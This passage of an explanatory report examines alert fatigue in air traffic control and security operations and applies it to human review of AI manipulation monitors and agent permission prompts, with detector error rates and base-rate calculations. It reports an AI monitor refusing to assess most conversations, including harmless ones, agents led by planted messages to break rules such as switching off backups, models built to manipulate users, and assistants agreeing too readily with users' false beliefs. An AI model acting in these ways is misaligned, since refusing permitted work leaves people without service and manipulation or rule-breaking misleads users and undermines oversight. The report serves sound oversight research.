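The researchers attribute the other 55 false alerts to the controllers. Some controllers closed an aircraft's flight record just before it left their airspace, probably to have fewer aircraft to manage. The software could then raise an alert even though the aircraft was a safe 1,000 feet above or below another. The controllers knew this habit triggered alerts.

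Fixing the duplicate positions would have removed 82% of the alerts, but the PPV would still have been only 3.5%, or two true alerts in 57. A stricter threshold would not reliably remove alerts from an aircraft that appears to be in conflict with itself, because the software calculates the distance as zero. An operator whose manipulation monitor raises many false flags should look for a common cause before changing the threshold.

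Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they usually analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen reported a heavier workload, and ten said they had a poorer grasp of the traffic. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, warns that deactivating such alerts removes a layer of protection against incidents.

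This partly supports Axelsson's prediction that people will ignore a system with a very low PPV even when they have time to check every alarm. The system raised slightly less than one alert a day, so volume alone can hardly explain why seven controllers inhibited the alerts. But most said they still checked, even though the PPV was far lower than in any of the laboratory experiments. They may have overstated their diligence, since few professionals would want to admit to switching off a safety system. There were only two true alerts in eleven months, too few to measure whether controllers had become less likely to respond to one.

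The region recorded no incident involving a false or missed alert. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers may have relied on other tools, including one that checks flight plans for conflicts further ahead. If so, the controllers' distrust may have been limited to one alert. Ruskin and colleagues, however, cite laboratory experiments in which errors by one automated aid quickly reduced people's trust in others that were working perfectly. If reviewers react in the same way, a monitor's poor flattery detector could lead them to dismiss correct flags from its detector for false claims.

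### Silenced speakers and switched-off cockpit systems

People who distrust an alert may also disable it. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a 1990s accident investigation that found someone at a control facility had muted the low-altitude alert speaker with paper and masking tape. The US National Transportation Safety Board responded with recommendations about alert speakers, and the FAA told managers to check that nobody was muting them.

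Allendoerfer and colleagues presume that staff found the sound so disruptive that they were willing to risk both safety and their jobs to quieten it. They discuss the case as an example of alerts that are too loud or too long, so the noise may have mattered more than earlier false alerts. The two causes are hard to separate, because people tolerate a loud alert more easily if it is usually right. The cause is also unclear in 11 accidents that the board later investigated, between 2002 and 2006, in which controllers either did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues say that desensitisation may have contributed, but a controller can also miss an alert because it is too quiet or hard to see.

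Pilots have their own collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which works independently of the controller. It first gives a traffic advisory about a nearby aircraft and then, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory with an instruction such as to climb. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) tested how pilots would react if an attacker made the system give repeated false advisories. Most often, the pilots limited the system to traffic advisories or switched it off. They mentioned the extra work and distraction of responding repeatedly.

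Those pilots had reason to act as they did, because following a false instruction to climb can bring an aircraft closer to other traffic. But a pilot who switches the system off also loses its true warnings, and TCAS is the last defence against a mid-air collision. Choosing traffic advisories only is more careful, because the pilot still learns of nearby aircraft. The experiment used an attack with false advisories in quick succession, so it can't show how often pilots disobey TCAS in normal flight. With a milder mixture of errors, Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots slowed down only slightly.

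Pilots can also respond to an alert without fully complying with it. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes pilots who delayed their response or did not follow the system's commands exactly. A record of only whether the pilot responded would show neither problem. Similarly, a review team that logs only whether someone opened a flag would not know when a reviewer had opened it but barely read the conversation.

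### Controllers, nurses and reviewers compared

A higher PPV is probably the main reason the US controllers showed no cry-wolf effect, while some hospital studies found slower responses. Between 42% and 72% of conflict alerts were true at the five centres. In the Philadelphia hospital, only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ward needed action. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because an alert can be true without requiring the controller to act. But controllers in the FAA analysis still responded to 38% of en-route conflict alerts, counting those where they had acted before the alert. With a PPV of 10%, a reviewer at the 2.50 threshold in the earlier example would be in a position closer to the intensive-care nurse's than the controller's.

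Controllers also have an independent view of the danger. As Ruskin and colleagues put it, they "do not passively wait" for the software. They watch the same aircraft before, during and after an alert, so they can often judge the alert at a glance. In the study by Wickens and colleagues, compliance fell in difficult conflicts, when controllers could not easily picture the problem, which supports this explanation. A nurse in another room cannot watch the patient this way. A reviewer can open the conversation, unlike a volunteer who cannot check an alarm, but the reviewer has not been following it and must start from the beginning. Reviewers also cannot act before the flag, because they normally see only flagged conversations.

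The number of alerts explains less than one might expect. The software raised about 24 alerts an hour in and around the en-route sectors that Allendoerfer and colleagues chose because they had many alerts. Each child filmed in Philadelphia set off about 21 an hour. Most sectors are quieter and a nurse often has more than one patient, so controllers probably have fewer alerts than nurses on average. But the West African controllers had far fewer still, and about a quarter of them inhibited the alerts, so a cap on flags alone may not preserve reviewers' trust.

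Clear procedures seem to do more to ensure that people respond to alerts than that they take them seriously. FAA rules require controllers to evaluate every conflict alert without delay, but let them decide what action to take. In one recorded exchange, a pilot asked why a correctly flown approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts. The controller blamed wrong altitudes in the software, but explained that "we're required to give it." The controller obeyed the rule, but had also told the pilot that the warning was meaningless. If a company required reviewers to open every flag, they could likewise comply without taking the flags seriously.

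Controllers soon find out if they have wrongly ignored an alert, because the two aircraft continue to converge on the display and the FAA records an error if they come too close. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, controllers are reluctant to suppress even nuisance alerts because they expect to be blamed if something then goes wrong. Reviewers rarely get such feedback, but a company could have a colleague reread a sample of the flags they dismissed and tell them the results.

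## Field studies of people who review security alerts and AI agents' actions

Security analysts work in teams called security operations centres, which watch an organisation's computer network for attacks. Unlike air traffic controllers, analysts who wrongly dismiss an alert may learn of the mistake only weeks later, or never. Developers who use AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on their computers, do similar work whenever they decide whether to let an agent act.

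People who review security alerts or AI agents' actions resemble the reviewers of a manipulation monitor more closely than nurses or controllers do. They read text or logs, which often don't contain enough information to judge the case. A large transfer of data out of a company may be a theft or a backup. Similarly, the bank assistant's message about a midnight deadline is manipulative if the deadline is invented and helpful if it is real, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the conversation alone.

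### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and then interviewed 21 people in seven security operations centres, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming.

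The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." In the survey, one respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200.

Most of the 99% were what analysts called "benign triggers", alerts that correctly report something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, and their monitoring tools correctly report every one. Analysts used "false alarm" for an alert with no security event behind it. This distinction may explain why analysts in an earlier interview study did not regard false positives as a significant problem, although researchers assumed they were.

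Reviewers need local knowledge to recognise a benign trigger. If a company trains its sales staff with an assistant that plays a pushy salesman, a manipulation monitor will correctly detect pressure tactics in every session. A reviewer who knows about the training programme can dismiss each flag in seconds, but one who doesn't may spend ten minutes on it.

Analysts often needed knowledge of this kind. One team investigated a heavy flow of data to another company before learning that its customer had just bought that company. Another spent time on strange traffic from a security tool that somebody had installed without telling the team. A third had a customer who sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alert, and the team could not switch off the rule without missing real attacks.

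Analysts' trust in alerts depended on more than accuracy. One incident responder had little respect for products whose makers would not say why an alert fired. Analysts thought more highly of alerts that combined several sources and of rules they had written for a particular customer. Those rules may have been better, but the interviews suggest that reviewers might trust a flag that shows the suspect sentence more than a score alone.

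Employers also influence what analysts do with doubtful alerts. Some judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. By contrast, analysts who monitored other companies' networks feared fines or looking incompetent, so they passed many doubtful alerts on to the customer.

Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking so many alarms can cause burnout and eventually desensitisation, but they relied on analysts' accounts and did not time or count responses. They also recruited through senior managers, who may have put forward their more conscientious staff. They open with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A team in Bangalore passed on an alarm about the malware, and the team in Minneapolis took no action. The researchers suggest that scepticism about alarms might explain this, but as with the hospital deaths, it is hard to establish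 afterwards why nobody acted.

### The source of the 0.01% figure

The survey by Ndichu and colleagues took its figure of about 0.01% from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues. Yang's team studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitoring software raised 14,429,534 alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, about 25,000 a day, and the researchers sorted them by cause.

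| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About one alert in 13,000 was linked to a successful attack, but that figure depends heavily on a single incident. An intruder who took over a database server in November 2021 set off 1,101 of the 1,114 linked alerts, and the other two successful attacks set off the remaining 13. Without the 2021 intrusion, the share would have been about one in 1.1 million. The number of attacks may matter more to the analysts than the number of alerts, and there were three successful attacks in 19 months.

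The figure also counts only attacks that succeeded. An alert about someone guessing passwords is correct even if the guesses fail. The positive predictive value (PPV) in the same data could therefore be 0.01%, or at least 27% if failed attacks are included. Similarly, operators of a manipulation monitor will report a far lower PPV if they count only the manipulative replies that changed a user's mind than if they count every attempt to manipulate.

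The centre's software dealt with 45% of alerts by automatically blocking their source, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine team members had worked every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert. The team cannot have examined most of these alerts individually, whether or not they trusted the software.

Two of the centre's analysts went through the alert categories with the researchers, but almost a quarter of the alerts still had no clear explanation. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and not documented. For the 28 successful attacks with usable dates, investigations took 53 days on average and 253 at most. An analyst who dismissed an early sign of one of these attacks might have waited that long for a full explanation.

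Network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and the centre learned of those four from users or other sources. In one, the intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency. The team then wrote a rule for that behaviour that caught a later case, so even late feedback can improve a monitor.

The data do not show whether false alerts made analysts less responsive. In the 2021 intrusion, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m. and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11 a.m. Fewer people work at night, which could explain the delay without alert fatigue. The team discovered attacks most often between 8 and 10 a.m., and more often on Mondays than on any other day.

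For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a true problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. Whether 83% is good depends on the mix of alarms, since someone who dismissed every alarm would also be right 83% of the time if 17% of them were true. Weak justifications would be a problem for a manipulation review team even if its reviewers were accurate, because a colleague who rereads a dismissed flag needs to know why the first reviewer dismissed it.

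### Approval rates for AI agents' actions

AI companies have published more about how people respond to permission prompts than about how their own staff respond to flags. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. These prompts are like flags from a monitor with a very low threshold, because they appear for every action of these types, whether or not anything looks wrong.

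Claude Code users approve nearly all of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave 97%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. Both articles introduce or promote an automated classifier that checks the agent's actions instead.

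But careful users would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI breaks down 10,000 actions by its own coding agent, Codex. Of these, 720 would have required a person's approval. A separate AI reviewer checked the 720 and refused seven. If it judged them correctly, someone who approved every request without reading it would have been right 99% of the time.

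Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some requests closely. But they may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, so the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure inattention.

### A planted dangerous command

The best evidence on attention comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

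Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people stop reading after many harmless prompts, but it accounts for little of the overall failure. If the testers had stayed at 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. Even early in the session, more than four in five approved a dangerous command. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts without reading them from their ordinary work, lacked the expertise to recognise the danger, or been concentrating on the coding task.

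The decline may also have occurred because the late group contained more hasty testers, since people who approve prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner than people who read each one. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they became less able to notice danger late in the session or just more reluctant to refuse.

Having less to lose than developers working on their own projects probably lowered the testers' refusal rate, while knowing that they were being evaluated probably raised it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier beat manual approval. Even with these reservations, a refusal rate of 13.6% is too low to suggest careful review, and few other studies of reviewers have planted a known danger. Willison, a software blogger, accepts that constant approval requests do not keep people safe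 but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through.

### Review time and experience

Neither company's articles on these products report how long people look at a request before approving it. The closest available figures are for finished code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 sets of changes that coding agents submitted to established projects in May and June 2026 and that the projects accepted. In 44.3% of cases, no person other than the author had reviewed the changes on GitHub. The median time to acceptance was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex, 25 minutes for Claude Code and 4.3 hours for Cursor. These times are a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading, because they include waiting and some developers may have read the code before submitting it.

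Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of Anthropic's research, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some may therefore have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, so counting only approvals would make their oversight appear to have fallen.

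Anthropic's account of the research, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives two explanations that don't require fatigue. It describes a steady accumulation of trust, and adds that some users may just have changed a setting they never wanted, because Claude Code asked for approval by default.

### How reviewers come to ignore flags

A review team could gradually come to ignore its flags, first reading each one more briefly, then dismissing similar flags in batches, then muting whole categories, and finally losing the skill to recognise manipulation. Researchers have observed some of these steps, but no study has followed the same reviewers through all of them.

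The decline in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with reviewers spending less time reading, but this is an inference because the company published no reading times. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These developers had replaced a full reading with a quicker check, and a reviewer of manipulation flags might do the same by reading only the monitor's summary.

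The evidence for batch dismissal is also thin. In a scenario for a proposed design that they have not yet tested, Conklin, Gao and North (2026, *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*) describe a submarine technician who learns which types of alert are nearly always harmless and closes or ignores them. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression and skimming by severity among analysts' habits, citing Alahmadi and colleagues, whose study measured neither. In that study's survey, 47% said they processed alerts by severity rating, but this may be a sensible way to decide what to read first.

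Muting is the best-documented step because it leaves a record in people's settings. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of the company's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

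The settings show what people muted but not why. Some may have distrusted the prompts, and others may have wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still received, not the requests they had muted. Similarly, a company could remove the most troublesome categories from its queue and then report that its reviewers read every flag. Muting would probably be harder for those reviewers than for developers, who can change their own settings, because a reviewer may need a manager's permission.

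Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on the last step, loss of skill. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate their work to an AI system get less practice at the thinking they need to check it. They build on a 1983 argument that the more a system automates, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. Their position paper gathers evidence from other research on automation and critical thinking, but includes no new measurements of people who supervise agents.

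Their argument applies less directly to flag reviewers, who practise judging conversations all day, than to developers, who stop practising when they let an agent write the code. Nearly all of the flagged conversations are harmless, which could make reviewers worse at recognising the rare true case, as in the visual-search experiments. Nobody has shown that this permanently reduces their skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also predict a feedback loop, so far unconfirmed, in which poor oversight affects the training of later AI systems. If a company retrained its manipulation monitor on the decisions of reviewers who dismissed true flags without reading them, the monitor would learn to give similar manipulation low scores, and reviewers would see less of it. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that security tools learn from analysts' judgements about false alarms, which is good advice only if analysts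 make those judgements carefully.

### Company disclosures about flagged conversations

Companies say less about their own reviewers than about their users. OpenAI's safety pages describe trained staff who assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. Anthropic's article on auto mode describes how a model graded Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The model rated each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for it.

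Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier checked actions. Users chose the mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The article does not say whether a person read any of the sessions or checked the model's grades. If a model does most of the grading, a company could process many more flags than its staff could read, but its figures would not measure human attention.

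To judge whether a company's reviewers still take flags seriously, an outsider would need to know how many flags each reviewer receives, how long they spend on each, what share they confirm, and how many planted test cases they miss. The articles from Anthropic and OpenAI on automated approval give none of these figures for staff who review flagged conversations. OpenAI says it monitors how often users override its automated reviewer, but its article does not give the rate.

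## Tests of manipulation detectors and estimates of how common manipulation is

The earlier worked examples used invented hit rates, false-alarm rates and base rates, which can be replaced with rough measured figures from two 2026 studies. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well AI models recognise manipulative replies, and researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere estimated how often conversations with Claude could distort a person's beliefs or choices. The studies use different definitions of what they measure, so combining their figures gives an illustration rather than a forecast.

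### A test set of manipulative replies

Real conversations have no labels marking which replies are manipulative, so Srivastav and colleagues created their own labeled examples. They set up two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, to manipulate on certain topics and answer normally on others. One version promoted Mercedes whenever it was asked about cars, another invented credentials for itself when answering legal questions, and another refused to discuss pizza on safety grounds.

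Their ten categories are strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive refusal, invented consensus, unsafe code, commercial promotion, political slant, telling users what they already believe, emotional manipulation and disinformation. Each category had about 400 questions with replies, and about half of the replies were manipulative. The manipulation was blatant and contained in a single reply, so the researchers regard the test as a best case and expect detectors to do worse on subtle manipulation spread over a long conversation.

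Simple classifiers, which learn from the wording of labelled examples, did badly when the test topic differed from the training topic. For example, a classifier trained on refusals to discuss pizza might be tested on refusals to discuss plants. In several categories, the classifiers missed most of the manipulation on the new topic. They also flagged many harmless replies that resembled the manipulative ones in their training.

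The researchers then tried large language models as judges. A "told" judge received a description of the tactic to look for. An "untold" judge decided whether a reply contained any hidden manipulation, without a list of tactics. The table gives error rates for six of the judges, averaged over the ten categories. The last column gives the sensitivity (d′) implied by the untold rates. This value is only approximate because the categories differ in difficulty.

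| Judge | Told: false alarms | Told: misses | Untold: false alarms | Untold: misses | Untold: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 44% | 3% | 90% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% | 1.7 |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% | 2.0 |

In the untold condition, o3 misses half of the manipulation and Claude Opus 4 flags two-thirds of the harmless replies. Srivastav and colleagues describe these as opposite weaknesses, but the d′ values suggest that the two models are about equally able to tell manipulative replies from harmless ones, and that Opus calls a reply manipulative on much weaker evidence. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation, which may also reflect a stricter threshold rather than a difference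 in ability.

All six are far less sensitive than the monitor with a d′ of 3 in the earlier examples. When 100 of 100,000 conversations were manipulative (a base rate of 0.1%) and a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that monitor caught 69 of the 100 at the textbook threshold and raised 620 false flags. Under the same conditions, a monitor as sensitive as untold GPT-5.4 would catch about 26 and raise about 570 false flags, if its scores followed the same bell-shaped curves.

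The averages also combine very different miss rates for different tactics. Untold GPT-5.4 missed 99.5% of the strategically vague replies and 58% of the unsafe code, but only 4% of the false authority, 6% of the disinformation, 7% of the invented consensus and 10% of the emotional manipulation. An operator who cares only about lies and emotional pressure could reasonably ignore the first two figures. On the other four tactics, GPT-5.4 missed about 7% of manipulative replies and flagged about 6% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, those rates would still give a PPV of only 1.5%.

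Some of the false alarms may have been correct. The researchers labelled each reply for only one tactic, so if a judge that hadn't been told which tactic to look for noticed a different one in a reply labelled harmless, that counted as a false alarm. This can't explain the misses, because those replies did contain manipulation.

### Accuracy when half the replies are manipulative

On this test set, where half of the replies are manipulative, 88% of the flags from untold GPT-5.4 would be correct. If 0.1% of replies were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, 0.7% of its flags would be correct.

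A balanced test can rank judges in the wrong order for a review team. Untold GPT-4.1 classified 80% of the replies correctly and o3 only 72%. But o3 raised far fewer false alarms, so at a base rate of 0.1%, about 1.6% of its flags would be correct (its PPV), compared with 0.4% for GPT-4.1. o3 is not clearly the better choice, because it would also miss half of the manipulation, but accuracy on the balanced test doesn't show this trade-off.

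The same problem affects attempts to improve a judge. Srivastav and colleagues gave three judges the definitions of all ten tactics at once. This raised each judge's F1 score, which the researchers count as an improvement over giving no definitions. For GPT-5.4, misses fell from 27% to 18%, but false alarms rose from 10% to 21%. In a queue with a base rate of 0.1%, adding the definitions would cut the PPV from 0.7% to 0.4% and double the reviewers' work.

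When told what to look for, GPT-4.1 made no errors on invented consensus, but that test set included only about 200 harmless replies, too few to confirm the very low false-alarm rate a monitor needs when manipulation is rare.

### GPT-6 Astra and messages between AI agents

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model than GPT-5.4, did almost perfectly on a related task. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) studied conversations among AI agents in which planted messages, each harmless on its own, together lead an agent to break a rule, for example by switching off backups. The conversations contained 10, 30 or 50 messages, including the planted ones. GPT-6 Astra identified all the planted messages and no others in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations.

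That result concerns explanation rather than detection, because the prompt gave Astra the forbidden action and asked which messages had supported it. Astra therefore had information about what to look for, as did the judges that were told, and the question also revealed that there was something to find.

Chidichimo ran a separate detection test without that help. The models received the rule and the messages and estimated the probability that the messages would lead to a violation. The test included 2,520 decoys in which the supporting facts did not connect. In one decoy, the maintenance work concerned a system called Harrow but the logs went to one called Kestrel. Another 2,520 conversations led only to permitted actions.

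At a probability threshold of 50%, Astra caught 66% of the harmful conversations and Google's Gemini 4 Argon caught 95%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of the 5,040 harmless ones. If those conversations were a fair sample of real traffic, each model's false-alarm rate in practice would probably be below 0.06%, and if 0.1% of conversations were harmful, more than half of either model's flags would be correct. None of the untold judges tested by Srivastav and colleagues comes close to that.

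Claude Fable 5.1 was much less useful as a monitor because it refused to assess most of the conversations, including harmless ones. If the operator treated each refusal as a flag, Fable's false-alarm rate on the decoys would be 63%. A manipulation monitor could similarly refuse to assess conversations about abuse or self-harm.

In another of Chidichimo's experiments, agents wrote their own messages in two simulated workplace tasks, and monitors tried to predict each violation before it happened. With a threshold that produced as many warnings as there were violations, 72% of Astra's warnings were correct and it caught 72% of the violations. Chidichimo then chose a threshold on episodes without special incentives or pressure and applied it to episodes with them. Astra's few warnings were correct, but it caught only 1% of the violations, while Gemini caught 66%. The estimate for Astra is very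 uncertain (interval 1% to 72%) because small changes in the calibration episodes changed the threshold a lot. A monitor that ranks cases well can therefore still fail if its operator sets the threshold on one kind of conversation and uses it on another.

These results show that recent models can detect some harmful combinations of messages with very few false alarms. They are weaker evidence that models can detect the manipulation of users, because Chidichimo's cases had a written rule and facts that either fitted together or did not. Conversations with users, like the one about the bank's midnight deadline, may lack such facts.

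### Harmful potential in 1.5 million Claude conversations

A base rate has to come from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations held during one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated those on scales from none to severe. The researchers worked from the ratings and from summaries that protected users' privacy.

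The scales measure the potential for three kinds of harm. A conversation has reality-distortion potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, for example if Claude agrees that a government agency is following them. It has value-judgment potential if the user relies on Claude for moral judgments, such as whether a partner is a bad person. It has action potential if Claude makes the user's personal decisions or writes messages that the user sends unchanged.

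Severe reality-distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

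These figures count potential for harm, much of which is not manipulation. Outright fabrication was rare in the conversations with moderate or severe reality-distortion potential. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and the user asked for more. A woman who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend may raise the action rating even if each message is honest and Claude has no aim of its own. The figures also come from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own service, so they are a poor guide to assistants that other companies instruct to sell something.

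The ratings don't show how often harm occurred either. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of it, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, because people may not notice the harm or may not return to the same conversation to mention it.

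The base rate may also change over time. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate. An operator who set a threshold in late 2024 would have had reason to check it by late 2025.

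### Positive predictive value at measured rates

The table applies the PPV formula to the base rates from Sharma and colleagues, as if they were rates of manipulation. It assumes a monitor that performs like untold GPT-5.4, with a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The last column uses the rates for untold o3 instead.

| Base rate | True flags per 100,000 conversations | False flags per 100,000 conversations | PPV with GPT-5.4's rates | PPV with o3's rates |
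|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076% (severe reality-distortion potential, all subjects) | 55 | 9,992 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% (upper limit for software) | 730 | 9,900 | 6.9% | 14% |
| 8% (relationships) | 5,840 | 9,200 | 39% | 58% |

With the same monitor, about 39% of flags in relationship conversations would be true, compared with about 0.6% (one in 180) when reviewers look for severe cases in all traffic. In tests by Getty and colleagues, 39% was the lowest PPV at which most volunteers still responded quickly. The PPV of the West African conflict alerts was also about 0.6%. The rows differ in severity as well as subject, because the 8% base rate includes moderate cases and the 0.076% base rate does not. An operator who wanted only severe cases would have a lower PPV in relationship conversations too.

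The workload can be unmanageable even when PPV is high. The relationship conversations would produce about 15,000 flags per 100,000, 50% more than each of the other rows, because far more of them would be worth flagging.

The calculation also mixes units, because GPT-5.4's error rates apply to single replies while the base rates apply to whole conversations. Suppose a monitor scored every reply in a harmless conversation of 20 replies and had a 10% chance of a false alarm on each. If the errors were independent, it would have an 88% chance of flagging the conversation at least once. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but an operator still can't apply a false-alarm rate for single replies to a monitor of long conversations.

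### Correcting a base-rate estimate for detector errors

The share of real traffic that a detector flags is not a reliable estimate of the base rate of manipulation, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If 0.1% of conversations were manipulative, a detector with the rates of untold GPT-5.4 would flag 10.06% of all conversations, about a hundred times the true share.

The share of conversations that a detector flags equals base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate. Solving for the base rate gives a correction:

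base rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.1006 − 0.10) / (0.73 − 0.10), which is the correct 0.1%. It works only if the operator knows both error rates accurately. The next table shows the corrected estimate if the true false-alarm rate is 10% but the operator believes it is 9% or 11%.

| True base rate | Estimate if the operator assumes 9% | Estimate if the operator assumes 10% | Estimate if the operator assumes 11% |
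|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | −1.5% |

The correction is still useful with an error of that size if the true rate is 8%, but if the true rate is 0.1%, it can give an estimate that is 17 times too high or negative. The test set of Srivastav and colleagues has roughly 2,000 harmless replies, enough to measure a 10% false-alarm rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points. The operator would need about 1.4 million to measure it to within 0.05 points.

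The estimates from Sharma and colleagues are open to the same doubt because they come from a model's ratings without this correction. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, which is far too few to detect or rule out an error that rare. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%, but a one-level difference matters because a mild conversation that Opus rated moderate would count towards the 8%. The researchers say that their method does not give high-precision estimates.

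The estimates could also be too low, because Haiku's first screening removed more than nine in ten conversations before Opus could rate them. To check what the screening missed, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, including those that Haiku would have removed. Haiku had excluded 11.7% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential. If that share held for all traffic, the true rates would be about an eighth higher, not counting any cases that Opus itself failed to recognise.

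### Sampling the unflagged conversations

As the check on Haiku illustrates, someone generally has to look at conversations the monitor did not flag. In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, careful reviewers would confirm 73 flags from 100,000 conversations, and the company might report that 0.073% of its conversations are manipulative. It would report the same figure whether the monitor had missed 27 manipulative conversations or 2,700.

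The operator can use a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate the base rate without relying on error rates from somebody else's test. The operator counts the flagged conversations that reviewers confirm as manipulative, then adds an estimate, based on the sample, of how many unflagged ones are manipulative. The sample has to be large because the 27 misses would be spread over about 90,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 3,300. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about three times in four.

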